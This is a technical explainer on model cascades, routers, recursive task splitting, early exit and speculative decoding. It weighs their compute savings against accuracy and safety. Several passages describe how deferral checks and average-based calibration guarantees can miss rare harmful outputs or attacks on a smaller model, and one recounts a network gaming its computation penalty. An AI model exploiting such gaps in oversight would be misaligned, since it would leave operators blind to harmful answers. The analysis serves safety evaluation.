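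expected number of questions = 1 + *pb* + (*pb*)² + … + (*pb*)^*L*

If *pb* is below 1, this sum stays below 1 / (1 − *pb*) however deep the tree can go. If *pb* equals 1, each level adds one question on average. If *pb* is above 1, each level has more questions on average than the one before, and only the depth limit keeps the sum finite.

With five subquestions per split and four levels below the top, the full tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions. If the system decides whether to split at the top question only, and runs the full tree whenever it defers, it answers an average of 1 + *p* × 780 questions. This is the earlier formula for a cascade, with 1 question for the student and 780 for the teacher. The table compares that design with one that decides at every question.

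| Deferral rate | *pb* | Choice at the top only | Choice at every question | Choice at every question, ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 79 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 157 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 235 | 13 | 171 |
| Always split | 5.0 | 781 | 781 | 12.2 million |

Deciding at each question whether to split it saves a very large number of calls, but the saving depends on three assumptions. The first is that each question takes one call, and relaxing this assumption changes little. If each split needs one extra call to plan it and another to combine the answers, the average number of calls rises from 1.9 to 2.3 at a deferral rate of 0.1, and from 13 to 18 at 0.3.

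The second assumption is that *p* is the same at every level, and the third is that a question's chance of splitting is independent of what happened above it. Both are doubtful. Subquestions should be easier than their parents, which lowers *p* at deeper levels. But the system only asks subquestions when the student has already failed on the parent, so they may be harder than an average query. If 10% of top questions split but 30% of the questions below them do, the average rises from 1.9 to 5.1.

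A system can therefore meet the condition on ordinary traffic but fail it on hard tasks. The executor in ADaPT completed only 43.3% of ALFWorld tasks alone, so the system must have split about half of them. If the steps of a four-step plan had failed just as often, *pb* would have been about 2. The actual value was probably lower, because the steps were presumably easier and a plan with alternatives can stop at the first success, but ADaPT also had a depth limit of three on that benchmark. Such a limit caps the computation, but the system must then give up on the hardest questions or accept a direct answer it has already judged unreliable.

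### Missing steps and wrong subanswers

Whenever the system accepts a direct answer, it skips the tree of subquestions below it. At a deferral rate of 0.1, any hybrid gives nine in ten top questions a single unexplained answer. If the system chooses whether to defer only at the top question, a deferred question gets the whole tree of 781 questions, and someone can inspect the reasoning down to its smallest steps. If it chooses at every question, a deferred top question gets a tree of about 10 on average, so almost 99% of the steps are missing from the record, even for queries the system identified as hard.

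This also changes *q*, the rate of harmful answers on deferred queries in the earlier calculation of expected harm. A mixture of teacher and student now answers each deferred query, so any safety property that depends on fine splitting may be lost. For example, a subquestion that looks easy enough to answer directly could contain an attack on the student.

A wrong subanswer can also make every answer above it wrong. In the earlier example, each top question that splits depends on an average of 8.5 direct answers. If one accepted answer in 100 is wrong, about 8% of those questions will depend on at least one wrong answer. The full tree has 625 questions at the bottom, so at the same error rate it would almost always contain a mistake. It does better only if its answers to the smallest questions are far more reliable or if the steps above them correct errors.

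Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues give a formula for when splitting helps. If no later step repairs a mistake, then

accuracy with splitting = D × M × A₁ × A₂ × … × A_*b*

Here D is the chance of splitting the question correctly, M is the chance of combining the answers correctly, and each A is the accuracy of one subanswer. If D and M are both 97% and the system answers each of five subquestions correctly 95% of the time, the final answer is right about 73% of the time. Splitting then helps only when the direct answer would be right less often than that. For splitting to help in general, D × M must exceed the accuracy of the direct answer, and every subquestion must be easier than the original question. Qwen3-Coder's losses at greater depth are consistent with this, since a model that often writes faulty code has a low D and a low M at every level.

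Direct answers can lose accuracy faster than split ones as inputs get longer. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) models the accuracy of a direct answer as falling exponentially with text length, while accuracy with recursive splitting depends on the number of levels and falls much more slowly. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) notes that errors spread in a single long chain of reasoning as well as in recursion. When a subtask finishes, the recursive system keeps only the answer and discards the intermediate reasoning, so mistakes in that reasoning don't distract the rest of the system.

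That protection is only partial, because a wrong answer still gets through, now without the reasoning that might have exposed it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the complete sequence still contains the work on each subproblem, but the model handling the parent question receives only the result. A person could audit the full record later, but the model that combines the answers has much less information for checking them.

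### Checking the combined answer

After ADaPT splits a task, it does not separately check whether the whole task succeeded. The controlling program combines the reported results of the steps using the planner's ANDs and ORs. If the executor wrongly reports that a step succeeded, the system can therefore report success on a task that failed.

Other systems do check, and they catch some kinds of error better than others. In the 2018 shortest-path problem, H asks X for the first point on the route and then tests whether that point is next to the start. If it isn't, H returns a question mark instead of a distance. This test catches impossible routes, but it misses a real neighbour that lies on a longer route, or a wrong distance for the rest of the journey.

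In their prompt for combining answers, Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tell the model that it may fix any mistakes it finds. They found that it could recover from obvious faults, such as a subproblem that asks it to reverse a list but contains no list, by ignoring the subanswers and solving the original problem directly. This backup is useful, but it works only if the model can solve the original problem directly, and the system normally splits a problem because it expects the model to fail at that.

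An answer can also be wrong even when every subanswer is right. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which like the 2018 work uses splitting to create training data, also tests having an untrained model split problems at the time of use. To add long numbers, the method cuts them into blocks and adds each block separately. Its rule for combining the blocks is valid only if no digit carries over from one block to the next, which holds for 23.3% of the test sums. For the other 76.7%, checking every block would not reveal the error, but checking the total by another method would.

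A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice. In one of Wang's tests, DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text. With two levels of calls, it returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text. Because the list is well formed and correct as physics, a check that didn't go back to the text could easily accept it.

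*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It splits a task into the smallest possible pieces, so every step is a chance to fail, but it checks for errors and corrects them at each one. The system discards outputs whose form suggests a mistake, particularly one that other calls are likely to share. Small steps are easier to check than a long result, and an error caught early can't affect later steps. A hybrid that accepts direct answers to large subquestions saves money by skipping these steps, but it also loses the checks that go with them.

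The checker has to be reliable. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports that splitting a task, solving it and evaluating the result each need their own training signal, so a model that gets better at solving problems won't necessarily get better at judging solutions. Its method trains the model to write its own marking criteria, and rewards criteria that rank attempts in line with verified outcomes. This requires tasks with verifiable outcomes. Transit-system design is not such a task, so checking the final recommendation would have to rely on the same kind of model judgment that produced the subanswers.

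## A small model that hands hard inputs to its teacher

The hybrids described so far add a deferral rule to a student trained only to answer. In *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) trained the student for deferral as well. They wanted a small network that answers easy inputs accurately and has low confidence on hard ones, so that its confidence shows when to call the teacher. Their teacher is a single large network rather than an amplified system, and most of their tests use labelled images, which makes errors and computation easy to count.

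### Training a student to have low confidence

An image classifier gives every possible class a probability. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities with the same kind of loss that AlphaGo Zero's network uses to learn from its search:

loss = −Σ target × log(student's probability)

summed over the classes, with the teacher's probabilities as the targets. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the targets.

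Rawat and colleagues kept this loss but changed some of the targets. The designer first chooses a set of easy classes for the student to handle, such as 30 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection. For images from those classes, the student still imitates the teacher. For all other images, the target for each class is

target = (1 − α) × true label + α / *L*

where the true label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, *L* is the number of classes, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With 100 classes and α = 0.6, the correct class gets a target of 40.6% and each of the others gets 0.6%. The student still learns which answer is right, but it also learns to give that answer a low probability. With α = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training on the correct labels.

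A second version sorts the training data by image instead of by class. An image counts as easy if the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities (the margin) exceeds a threshold. Other variants add an "abstain" class, which the student learns to choose for hard images.

In use, the student classifies every image first, and the system defers to the teacher if the student's own margin is too small. With a threshold of 0.4, if the student gives "otter" 50% and "seal" 45%, the margin is 0.05 and the teacher decides. If "otter" gets 50% and no other class gets more than 2%, the margin is at least 0.48 and the student's answer stands. Alternatively, the system can ignore the margin and defer whenever the student predicts a class outside the easy set.

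### What the savings count

In the main CIFAR-100 tests, the teacher was EfficientNet-L2, which classifies 94.4% of the images correctly and uses about 478 billion arithmetic operations per image. The student, ResNet-32, uses 72 million, about 6,600 times fewer. When the system sent the roughly 40% of images with the smallest margins to the teacher, it nearly matched the teacher's accuracy with about 60% less computation. Because the student uses so little computation, the saving roughly equals the share of images it classifies without the teacher.

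The margin was a good way to choose which images to defer. Deferring a random 40% would have given an accuracy of only about 81%, because a standard ResNet-32 student scores 72% alone. But the special training added little, since an ordinarily distilled student also came close to the teacher's accuracy at the same deferral rate.

The paper's summary gives a smaller saving, 45% less compute at the teacher's accuracy. It comes from a different experiment, whose teacher was ResNet-56, a small network with 75% accuracy that needs 128 million operations per image. Compared with this teacher, the student's compute is no longer negligible. ResNet-32 needs 56% as much compute as the teacher, so it could not save 45% even if it never deferred. The smallest student, ResNet-8, needs one-eighth as much. By the earlier cascade formula, it would save 45% if it deferred about 42% of the images.

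Rawat and colleagues also report results for deferral by predicted class. A ResNet-32 student trained with 30 easy classes reached 88% accuracy together with its teacher, compared with 72% for the standard student alone. The student answered only 26% of the images, and the teacher, which is 94.4% accurate, answered the rest. If a standard student had answered a random 26% of the images instead, the combined accuracy would have been 0.26 × 72% + 0.74 × 94.4%, or about 89%. The table makes the same comparison for other students, using EfficientNet-L2's accuracy of 88.6% on ImageNet, a larger image collection.

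| Images and student | Training on hard classes | Answered by student | Accuracy with teacher | Accuracy if deferral were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | α = 0 | 26% | 88% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | α = 0.6 | 32% | 86% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | "abstain" class | 25% | 90% | 89% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3-0.75 | α = 0 | 23% | 84% | 84% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3-0.75 | α = 0.6 | 37% | 78% | 81% |

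On a balanced mix of images, then, deferring by class was about as good as deferring at random, because the student answered some images it should have deferred. The first student answered 74% of the images from the easy classes, which is 22% of all images. It answered 26% in total, so the other 4% must have been images from hard classes that it mistook for easy ones. About one in seven of the answers the system used from this student was therefore certain to be wrong.

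The method works much better on the kind of inputs it was designed for. On images from the 30 easy classes alone, the first student and its teacher reached 88% accuracy with the student answering 74% of them, while random deferral would have given about 77%. Rawat and colleagues argue that real inputs often come mostly from a few common classes, in which case the method would save more computation than it does on a balanced test.

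They also tested the approach on a language task, a reading test in which the teacher wrote its answer as text while the student marked a passage in the source. Because of this difference, the student could not copy the teacher's probabilities. It learned from the correct answers, and the likelihood the teacher assigned to each one separated easy questions from hard ones. An amplified teacher would create a similar mismatch, because it produces a finished answer with no probabilities for the alternatives.

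### Chow's rule and the ideal rule

Chow's rule (1970) provides a theoretical basis for deferring at low confidence. Suppose a system receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a penalty of *c* for declining to answer. The expected penalty for answering is the chance of being wrong, so the system should decline whenever that chance is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.05, it should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. A cascade that defers at low confidence follows the same rule, but calls the teacher instead of declining. This is exactly right if the teacher never makes mistakes.

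Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the ideal rule for a teacher that can also be wrong. Keeping a query costs the chance that the student is wrong. Deferring it costs the chance that the teacher is wrong, plus *c* for the call. The system should therefore defer when

P(teacher is right) − P(student is right) > *c*

Suppose the student has a 55% chance of classifying one image correctly and the teacher has a 56% chance. On another image, the student has an 85% chance and the teacher 99%. A confidence rule defers the first image before the second. With *c* at 0.05, the ideal rule defers only the second, because the teacher's chance of being right on the first is just one percentage point higher than the student's.

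The value of *c* is the number of errors the operator considers as bad as one teacher call, so at 0.05 the operator would make up to 20 calls to prevent one error. The same reasoning applies to rare harmful answers. In the opening example, one in 100,000 kept student answers is harmful, compared with one in 10 million teacher answers, so deferring an average kept query is worthwhile if a harmful answer is worse than the cost of about 101,000 teacher calls. If failures would be catastrophic, the ideal rule would send almost every query to the teacher unless the system could identify queries on which the student was just as safe.

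Jitkrittum and colleagues also proved that deferring based on student confidence gives the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate if ranking queries by the student's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the teacher. The two rankings match if the teacher is equally reliable on every query, even if it is imperfect.

### When confidence is a poor guide

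Deferring based on the student's confidence alone can work poorly when the teacher is a specialist. In one experiment, the student learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the larger teacher trained on every dog image and a varying fraction of the other images. This rule worked about as well as one that used both models' confidence when the teacher trained on all the images. But when the teacher saw only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, the rule sent it difficult non-dog images even though it was worse at them than the student.

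An amplified teacher can also be a specialist in this sense, because some tasks, such as translation, are harder to do well when split up. If the student has low confidence in a translation, sending the input to such a teacher could make the answer worse.

Confidence is also a poor guide to when to defer if neither model can find the answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes. The student had low confidence on these images, so the confidence rule deferred them to the teacher, which had learned from the same random labels and was no better. In a deployed assistant, questions that depend on information neither model has would waste teacher calls in the same way.

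The third problem is distribution shift. In another experiment, both models were trained on 500 images from each common class and only 50 from each rare one, then tested on equal numbers of images from every class. The larger teacher did better on the rare classes. A rule based only on the student's confidence missed many of the images where the teacher had this advantage.

Damaged inputs can have a similar effect. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) found that image cascades could cut energy use by up to a factor of ten on clean data with competitive accuracy. On corrupted images from ten classes, the large model stayed accurate, but the small models' confidence no longer indicated which images to defer. With a hundred classes, the large model failed too, so better deferral could not have restored accuracy.

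A learned deferral rule can correct some of these mistakes. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a very small network on held-out examples, scoring each 1 if only the teacher was right, −1 if only the student was right, and 0 otherwise. The network takes only the student's class probabilities as input, so it can estimate the benefit of deferring without calling the teacher. It beat deferring based on the student's confidence alone in all three experiments. But in a version where the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other images, the specialist's errors were harder to predict, and the rule fitted the held-out examples closely but did not work on new ones.

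*Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) applies the same approach to language models. It calls a deferral a rescue if the larger model corrects a wrong answer and a harm if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A system that only predicts the small model's errors may mostly defer questions that both models get wrong. This is a particular concern with a distilled student, which has learned to reproduce its teacher's mistakes.

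### Learning from deferred queries

Online cascade learning uses the teacher's answer to each deferred query both to respond to the user and to train the student. At first the student is weak and the system defers almost every query, but it defers fewer as the student improves. The system can also train the deferral rule by checking whether the student would have agreed with the teacher on each deferred query.

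The early teacher calls are a temporary expense. Suppose, as in the opening example, that a student answer costs 1 unit and a teacher answer 1,000. If the deferral rate falls steadily from 100% to 10% over the first 100,000 queries and then stays there, the average cost over a million queries is about 146 units, roughly 85% less than using the teacher for every query. A student that starts out fully trained would save 90%. These figures exclude the cost of the extra training.

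Online learning also helps with distribution shift, because the training questions come from real traffic. If users begin asking about a new subject and the student's confidence drops, the teacher answers those questions and the student learns from them.

The system learns only from queries it defers, so if the student is confidently wrong, the teacher never sees the query and the mistake can persist indefinitely. A random audit of the queries the student keeps, like AlphaGo Zero's check on resigned games, would correct the common mistakes. Auditing 1% of them would add about 9 units to the average cost in the example, but the audit would include a harmful answer only about once every 11 million queries, and someone would still have to notice that the teacher's answer differed in a way that mattered.

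The deferred queries are also unrepresentative, because they are mostly hard. Training on them alone could damage ordinary performance, as puzzle training did for the chess network. Mixing in easy queries should reduce this risk.

### Cheap and expensive language models

In language model hybrids, the cheaper model is often an off-the-shelf product instead of a distilled copy of the expensive one. The approach became popular through FrugalGPT (2023), a cascade that passes a query through increasingly capable models, and RouteLLM, a router that learns from human preferences between answers. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) cites cost savings of up to 98% for FrugalGPT at the quality of the best single model, and a more than twofold cost reduction for RouteLLM. Routing later reached a mass audience with GPT-5, which launched with its own router.

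The 98% saving is a best case. If queries cost roughly the same on the most expensive model, a system that saves 98% can send at most 2% of them to that model, so cheaper models must have handled nearly all the queries in that test. A system that halves costs can send up to half its queries to the expensive model.

Routing could also give better answers than any single model if different models succeed on different questions. Much of the research from 2026 tests whether routing can achieve this, which is harder than matching the best model at a lower cost.

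### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out a simple limit. If every model in a pool answers a question wrongly, no router, cascade or vote that picks one of their answers can be right. Let β be the share of questions on which this happens. Accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, and the most that perfect selection can add to the best single model is

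possible gain = share the best model gets wrong − β

Chen measured β for pools drawn from 67 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Perfect selection | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open-ended mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

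These estimates rest on few shared failures, 17 in mathematics and 5 in programming, so the true rate in mathematics could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The multiple-choice result also overstates what a real router could achieve, because perfect selection counts every lucky guess as a success, and no real router could identify those guesses. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would miss is about one in three million. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model failed on 10 of 79 science questions.

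Testing the models in pairs does not reveal this limit. Suppose each of three models is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. All three fail together on a quarter of questions if the number of wrong models is always odd, but never if it is always even. Tests on single models or pairs give the same results in both cases. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, and the actual rate was about two and a half times that.

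This matters for an amplified teacher that relies on several copies to outvote a bad one. A developer couldn't infer how often the whole group fails from evidence that two copies rarely fail together, and would have to measure it directly.

### Routers that cannot tell which model will be right

Even when some model has the right answer, routers seldom select that model. Chen tested four routers on 15 models with a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, where perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. The best router captured 9% of the possible gain, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could have been a loss. Two others did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths and chose the same top model for every question.

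Chen picked the best single model using the test answers, which makes the routers look somewhat worse than they would against a model chosen in advance. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found the same bias when judging routers on harm.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points in accuracy, and the best configurations were between 10.6 and 29.4 points below perfect selection. K-nearest neighbours, which finds similar questions in the training data and chooses the model that did best on them, was among the leading methods on every benchmark.

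The routers had mostly learned which models are good on average. That is enough for easy questions, but on hard questions, which few models could answer, the right choice was often a model with a weaker overall record. These hard questions made up 8.5% to 43.2% of the benchmarks and accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall. Some pairs of leading routers chose different models on up to 70% of questions and still had nearly equal accuracy, because when they differed, each was right about as often as the other.

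Lu and colleagues tried to improve routing by increasing the training data from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using a larger network to read the questions, and tuning that network for routing. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points across eight routers and stayed 13.27 points below perfect selection. Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this gap, since 93% of it remained when they asked each model the same questions ten times and took the majority result.

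The shortfall matters less for a hybrid of one student and one teacher, which doesn't have to find the one model in nine that happens to be right and can fall back on the teacher when in doubt. But the hybrid still has to predict when the student will be right, and results from Lu and colleagues suggest that the query alone is weak evidence of this. They took pairs of models in which one had answered a question correctly and the other had not. On their own benchmark, the nearest-neighbour router ranked the correct model higher 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the other four benchmarks, the figure ranged from 68% to 89%.

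A cascade can use the student's attempt as well. In one of Chen's experiments, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. This agreement score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 89.9% of the time. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute, in which a small classifier reads the student's internal activations before it starts writing and estimates the student's chance of success. A two-model cascade using this estimate clearly beat random allocation. Lu and colleagues also suggest giving routers part of a model's attempted answer.

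### Routers that always choose the same model

A router can also keep choosing premium models when a cheaper one would do equally well, as *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) describes. Its remedy, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models for each query. If two models are close enough in expected quality, the training treats them as equal and favours the cheaper one. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, EquiRouter had the second-best combined score when accuracy and cost counted equally, but its lead over most rivals was tiny.

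*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to noisy training labels. A single success or failure on a question is weak evidence of which model suits it, so the method groups similar questions and trains the router on each model's results across the group.

Garg and Sagtani found that standard routers collapsed in the opposite direction, choosing the smallest model for every query. They ran 51,689 queries through four models from Google's Gemma 4 family and labelled each query with the smallest model that answered it well. The smallest of the four was the right choice for 79.3% of the queries in the routers' training data. Routers trained on random features or shuffled labels also chose it every time, so a router that scores 79% on this task may have learned nothing about the queries.

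If the router collapses to always choosing the teacher, the hybrid keeps the teacher's safety but saves the operator nothing. Collapse to the student keeps costs low but loses the teacher's safety. A developer can detect either kind by checking the deferral rate on a varied set of queries, including some that the student is known to fail.

### Errors in measuring the gain

Some of the published gains may come from faulty grading. Garg and Sagtani used a Gemma 4 model to grade the answers and compared its grades with the correct answers where these were available. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the largest model beat the smallest by 15.9 percentage points according to the grader and by 28.9 according to the correct answers. On MedQA, a medical test, the gap was 50.7 points according to the grader and 40.4 according to the correct answers. The grader tended to mark down correct answers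 on MMLU and, on MedQA, to reward large models for confident prose that led to the wrong choice.

Limits on answer length added to the problem by cutting off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers. Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of what routing can gain are substantially inflated. Their own figures are more mixed, since the grader understated the benefit of a larger model on MMLU. In a hybrid, if the training labels understate the teacher's advantage, the router learns to defer too little, and if they overstate it, the operator pays for teacher calls that don't help.

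### How much of the promised saving survives

The 2026 studies don't show how much of FrugalGPT's 98% cost saving or RouteLLM's twofold saving still holds, because they mostly report accuracy, or a score that combines accuracy and cost, instead of the cost of matching a fixed level of quality. The 9% that Chen's best router captured is a share of the possible accuracy gain, not of the cost saving.

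Garg and Sagtani's labels give a rough idea of how much routing could save. The smallest model was good enough for 50.3% of queries, and only 5.5% needed the largest. Suppose a model's cost is proportional to the number of parameters it uses per step, which is about 2 billion for the smallest model, 4 billion for each of the middle two and 31 billion for the largest. A perfect router that sent the queries no model could answer to the smallest model would then cost about 87% less than always using the largest. Always using the smallest would save about 94%, but the share of good answers would drop from 66.9% to 50.3%, so a saving means little unless the quality is the same.

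Chen's cascade is the best evidence that a real system can keep a good part of this. GPT-5-nano alone scored 74.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 92.1%. With its threshold set on separate questions, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than randomly mixing the two models at the same cost. To gain as much by random mixing, an operator would have to send roughly another two-thirds of all queries to Opus. When Chen added noise to the agreement score until it was little better than chance, the cascade's advantage over random mixing fell from 12.1 points to 1.2.

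## Early exit and speculative decoding, and what each guarantees

A cascade or router chooses a model for a whole query, but a system can also save computation within a single answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and even a hard answer contains many tokens that are easy to predict. With early exit, the easy tokens pass through only part of the network. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Both methods have a proof that limits how far the output can depart from the large model's. The proof for early exit limits only the average departure, while speculative decoding in its original form allows none.

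### Adaptive computation time

Networks that learn how long to compute go back largely to Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one input at a time and updates an internal state after each. Graves allowed several updates per input. After each update, an extra unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on to the next input once these numbers add up to 0.99. Training minimises

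loss = prediction error + τ × computation time

where τ is the price of computation.

In one test, the network received up to 64 binary digits at once and had to determine whether the number of ones was odd. Networks limited to a single update were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a variable number of updates and a low τ, the average error fell below 5%. The gains on ordinary language were small, although the network used more updates where the next character was hard to predict, such as after a space.

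The results depended heavily on τ, which Graves had to choose by hand, and the method does not limit the errors that skipping steps might cause. The time penalty also needed careful design. When Graves penalised the expected number of steps instead, networks learned to keep that number low while still computing for a long time, by setting the probability of stopping at the first step just below the threshold.

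### Leaving a language model early

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied early exit to transformers. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is a stack of layers, and normally every token passes through all of them. The paper's method, CALM, can stop after any layer and output the token that layer ranks highest. The student is in effect the lower layers of the teacher. The main tests used a version of Google's T5 model with eight layers in the part that generates the output.

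After each layer, CALM calculates a confidence score and exits if the score reaches a threshold λ. Schuster and colleagues compared three scores:

- **Softmax response** is the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the same margin that Rawat and colleagues used for images.
- **Hidden-state saturation** is the similarity between the layer's internal state and the previous layer's. A state that has stopped changing may have settled on an answer.
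- **The early-exit classifier** is a small added component, trained to predict whether the layer's top token is the one the full network would choose.

Softmax response generally used the fewest layers, but it requires computing a probability for every vocabulary token after each layer. When the researchers calibrated CALM for news summaries at their strictest text tolerance, softmax response made the model 1.41 times as fast but more than doubled the arithmetic in the layers that write the output. Much of that extra arithmetic can run in parallel, so it adds little delay.

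An early exit also affects later tokens. To process a token at layer five, the network uses the layer-four states of all earlier tokens, but a token that exited at layer two has no layer-four state. CALM copies that token's last computed state into the layers it skipped. To measure the effect of copying alone, Schuster and colleagues built an idealised version that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the full network's. Its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full network, so copying does little harm. It used an average of only 1.53 layers per token, so a perfect confidence score could save a lot of computation.

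A wrong token does more damage, because the model builds the rest of the text on it. When the researchers forced a wrong token into a summary, the result was worse the earlier it came. They therefore made the threshold strict at first and relaxed it as the text grew:

threshold at token *t* = 0.9 × λ + 0.1 × e^(−*dt*/*N*)

Here *N* is the maximum length and *d* sets how quickly the threshold falls. With a fixed threshold, trying to save more computation could suddenly reduce similarity to the full model's text by more than 10 points. The falling threshold gave several settings in between.

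### Calibrating the exit threshold

CALM's guarantee covers complete outputs, although the system decides about exits token by token. Let Y_full be the full model's output for a prompt, Y_early the output with early exits, and D a measure of how different the two texts are, from 0 to 1. The operator chooses a tolerance δ and a failure probability ε, and calibration then ensures that

P( E[ D(Y_early, Y_full) ] ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

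E is the average over new prompts, and P is the probability over the random choice of calibration prompts. With probability at least 1 − ε, calibration produces a threshold that keeps the average difference from the full model to at most δ. Schuster and colleagues set ε to 0.05 throughout.

To find the threshold, they used a statistical procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021). It treats each candidate λ as unsafe until the data provide enough evidence against that assumption. The search starts with a strict threshold and lowers it in steps of, say, 0.05. At each step, the operator runs both versions of the model on *n* calibration prompts, measures the average difference Ê, and calculates

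p-value = e^(−2*n*(δ − Ê)²)

for Ê below δ. This is an upper limit on the chance of seeing such a low average if the true average were above δ. If it is no more than ε, the threshold passes and the operator tries the next lower one. At the first failure, the search ends and the operator keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system uses the full model.

With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration prompts, a threshold passes only if the measured difference is 0.061 or less. With 10,000 prompts, the limit rises to 0.088. Schuster and colleagues used a tighter formula, which allows the measured difference to be closer to δ.

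They also offer a second guarantee, which limits the loss of quality instead of the difference in wording. It compares both outputs with reference answers, so it needs labelled data, but it doesn't penalise an early-exit answer that is different but equally good. The table gives the results for softmax response on news summaries, English-to-French translation and questions about Wikipedia passages.

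| Guarantee | Summaries: layers used | Speed-up | Translation: layers used | Speed-up | Questions: layers used | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text difference at most 0.1 | 5.73 | 1.41 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| Text difference at most 0.25 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 1.76 | 2.83 | 1.03 | 1.88 |
| Quality loss at most 0.02 | 3.75 | 1.96 | 3.19 | 2.10 | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| Quality loss at most 0.05 | 1.73 | 3.53 | 1.96 | 2.73 | 1.65 | 1.63 |

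The speed-ups are for the whole model, including the part that processes the prompt. Short answers to questions gain less because processing the prompt takes up much of the total time.

### How a 5% tolerance can hide every dangerous failure

The guarantee limits an average, so a few very bad outputs can hide among many good ones. Suppose an operator sets δ to 0.05, and one query in 10,000 is dangerous. On ordinary queries the early-exit output differs from the full model's by an average of 0.04. On every dangerous query it is completely different, with a D of 1, and harmful. The overall average is then

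0.9999 × 0.04 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0401

which is comfortably within the tolerance. Out of a million queries, all 100 dangerous ones fail and the guarantee still holds. It would hold even if one query in 100 were dangerous, since the average would then be 0.0496. Calibration would probably not reveal the problem either, because a set of 1,000 prompts would contain no dangerous query about nine times in ten.

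The guarantee also doesn't identify which outputs depart from the full model's, so the operator can't send those for review. It applies only to queries that resemble the calibration set, and an attacker will choose queries that don't. D also measures wording, which can be a poor guide to harm. Dropping the word "not" from a 20-word safety instruction changes word overlap, one of CALM's measures, by less than 0.03.

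An operator could calibrate separately on dangerous queries and use a measure of harm for D. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 of these queries leads to a harmful departure, the operator would need to test about 3,000 of them and find no harmful departures. This is feasible only if the operator can collect dangerous queries like the ones users will send. Guarantees against catastrophe itself need different assumptions.

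### How speculative decoding keeps the large model's output

Speculative decoding, introduced by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, never relies on the small model's judgment. The small model drafts several tokens in a row. The large model then processes the whole draft in one pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at each position. Let S(x) be the small model's probability for a drafted token x and L(x) the large model's. The system accepts the token with probability

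min(1, L(x) / S(x))

If speculative decoding rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, L − S), which favours tokens the small model proposes too rarely. If it accepts the whole draft, it samples one more token from the probabilities the large model has already computed in the same pass. Every pass of the large model therefore yields at least one token.

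If the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", the large model might assign them probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the small model assigns them 90% and 10%.

- The small model drafts "yes" 90% of the time. The system accepts it with probability 0.6 / 0.9, or two-thirds, so an accepted "yes" occurs 60% of the time and a rejected one 30%.
- After a rejection, the replacement must be "no", because "no" is the only token that the large model rates higher than the small model does.
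- The small model drafts "no" 10% of the time, and the system always accepts it.

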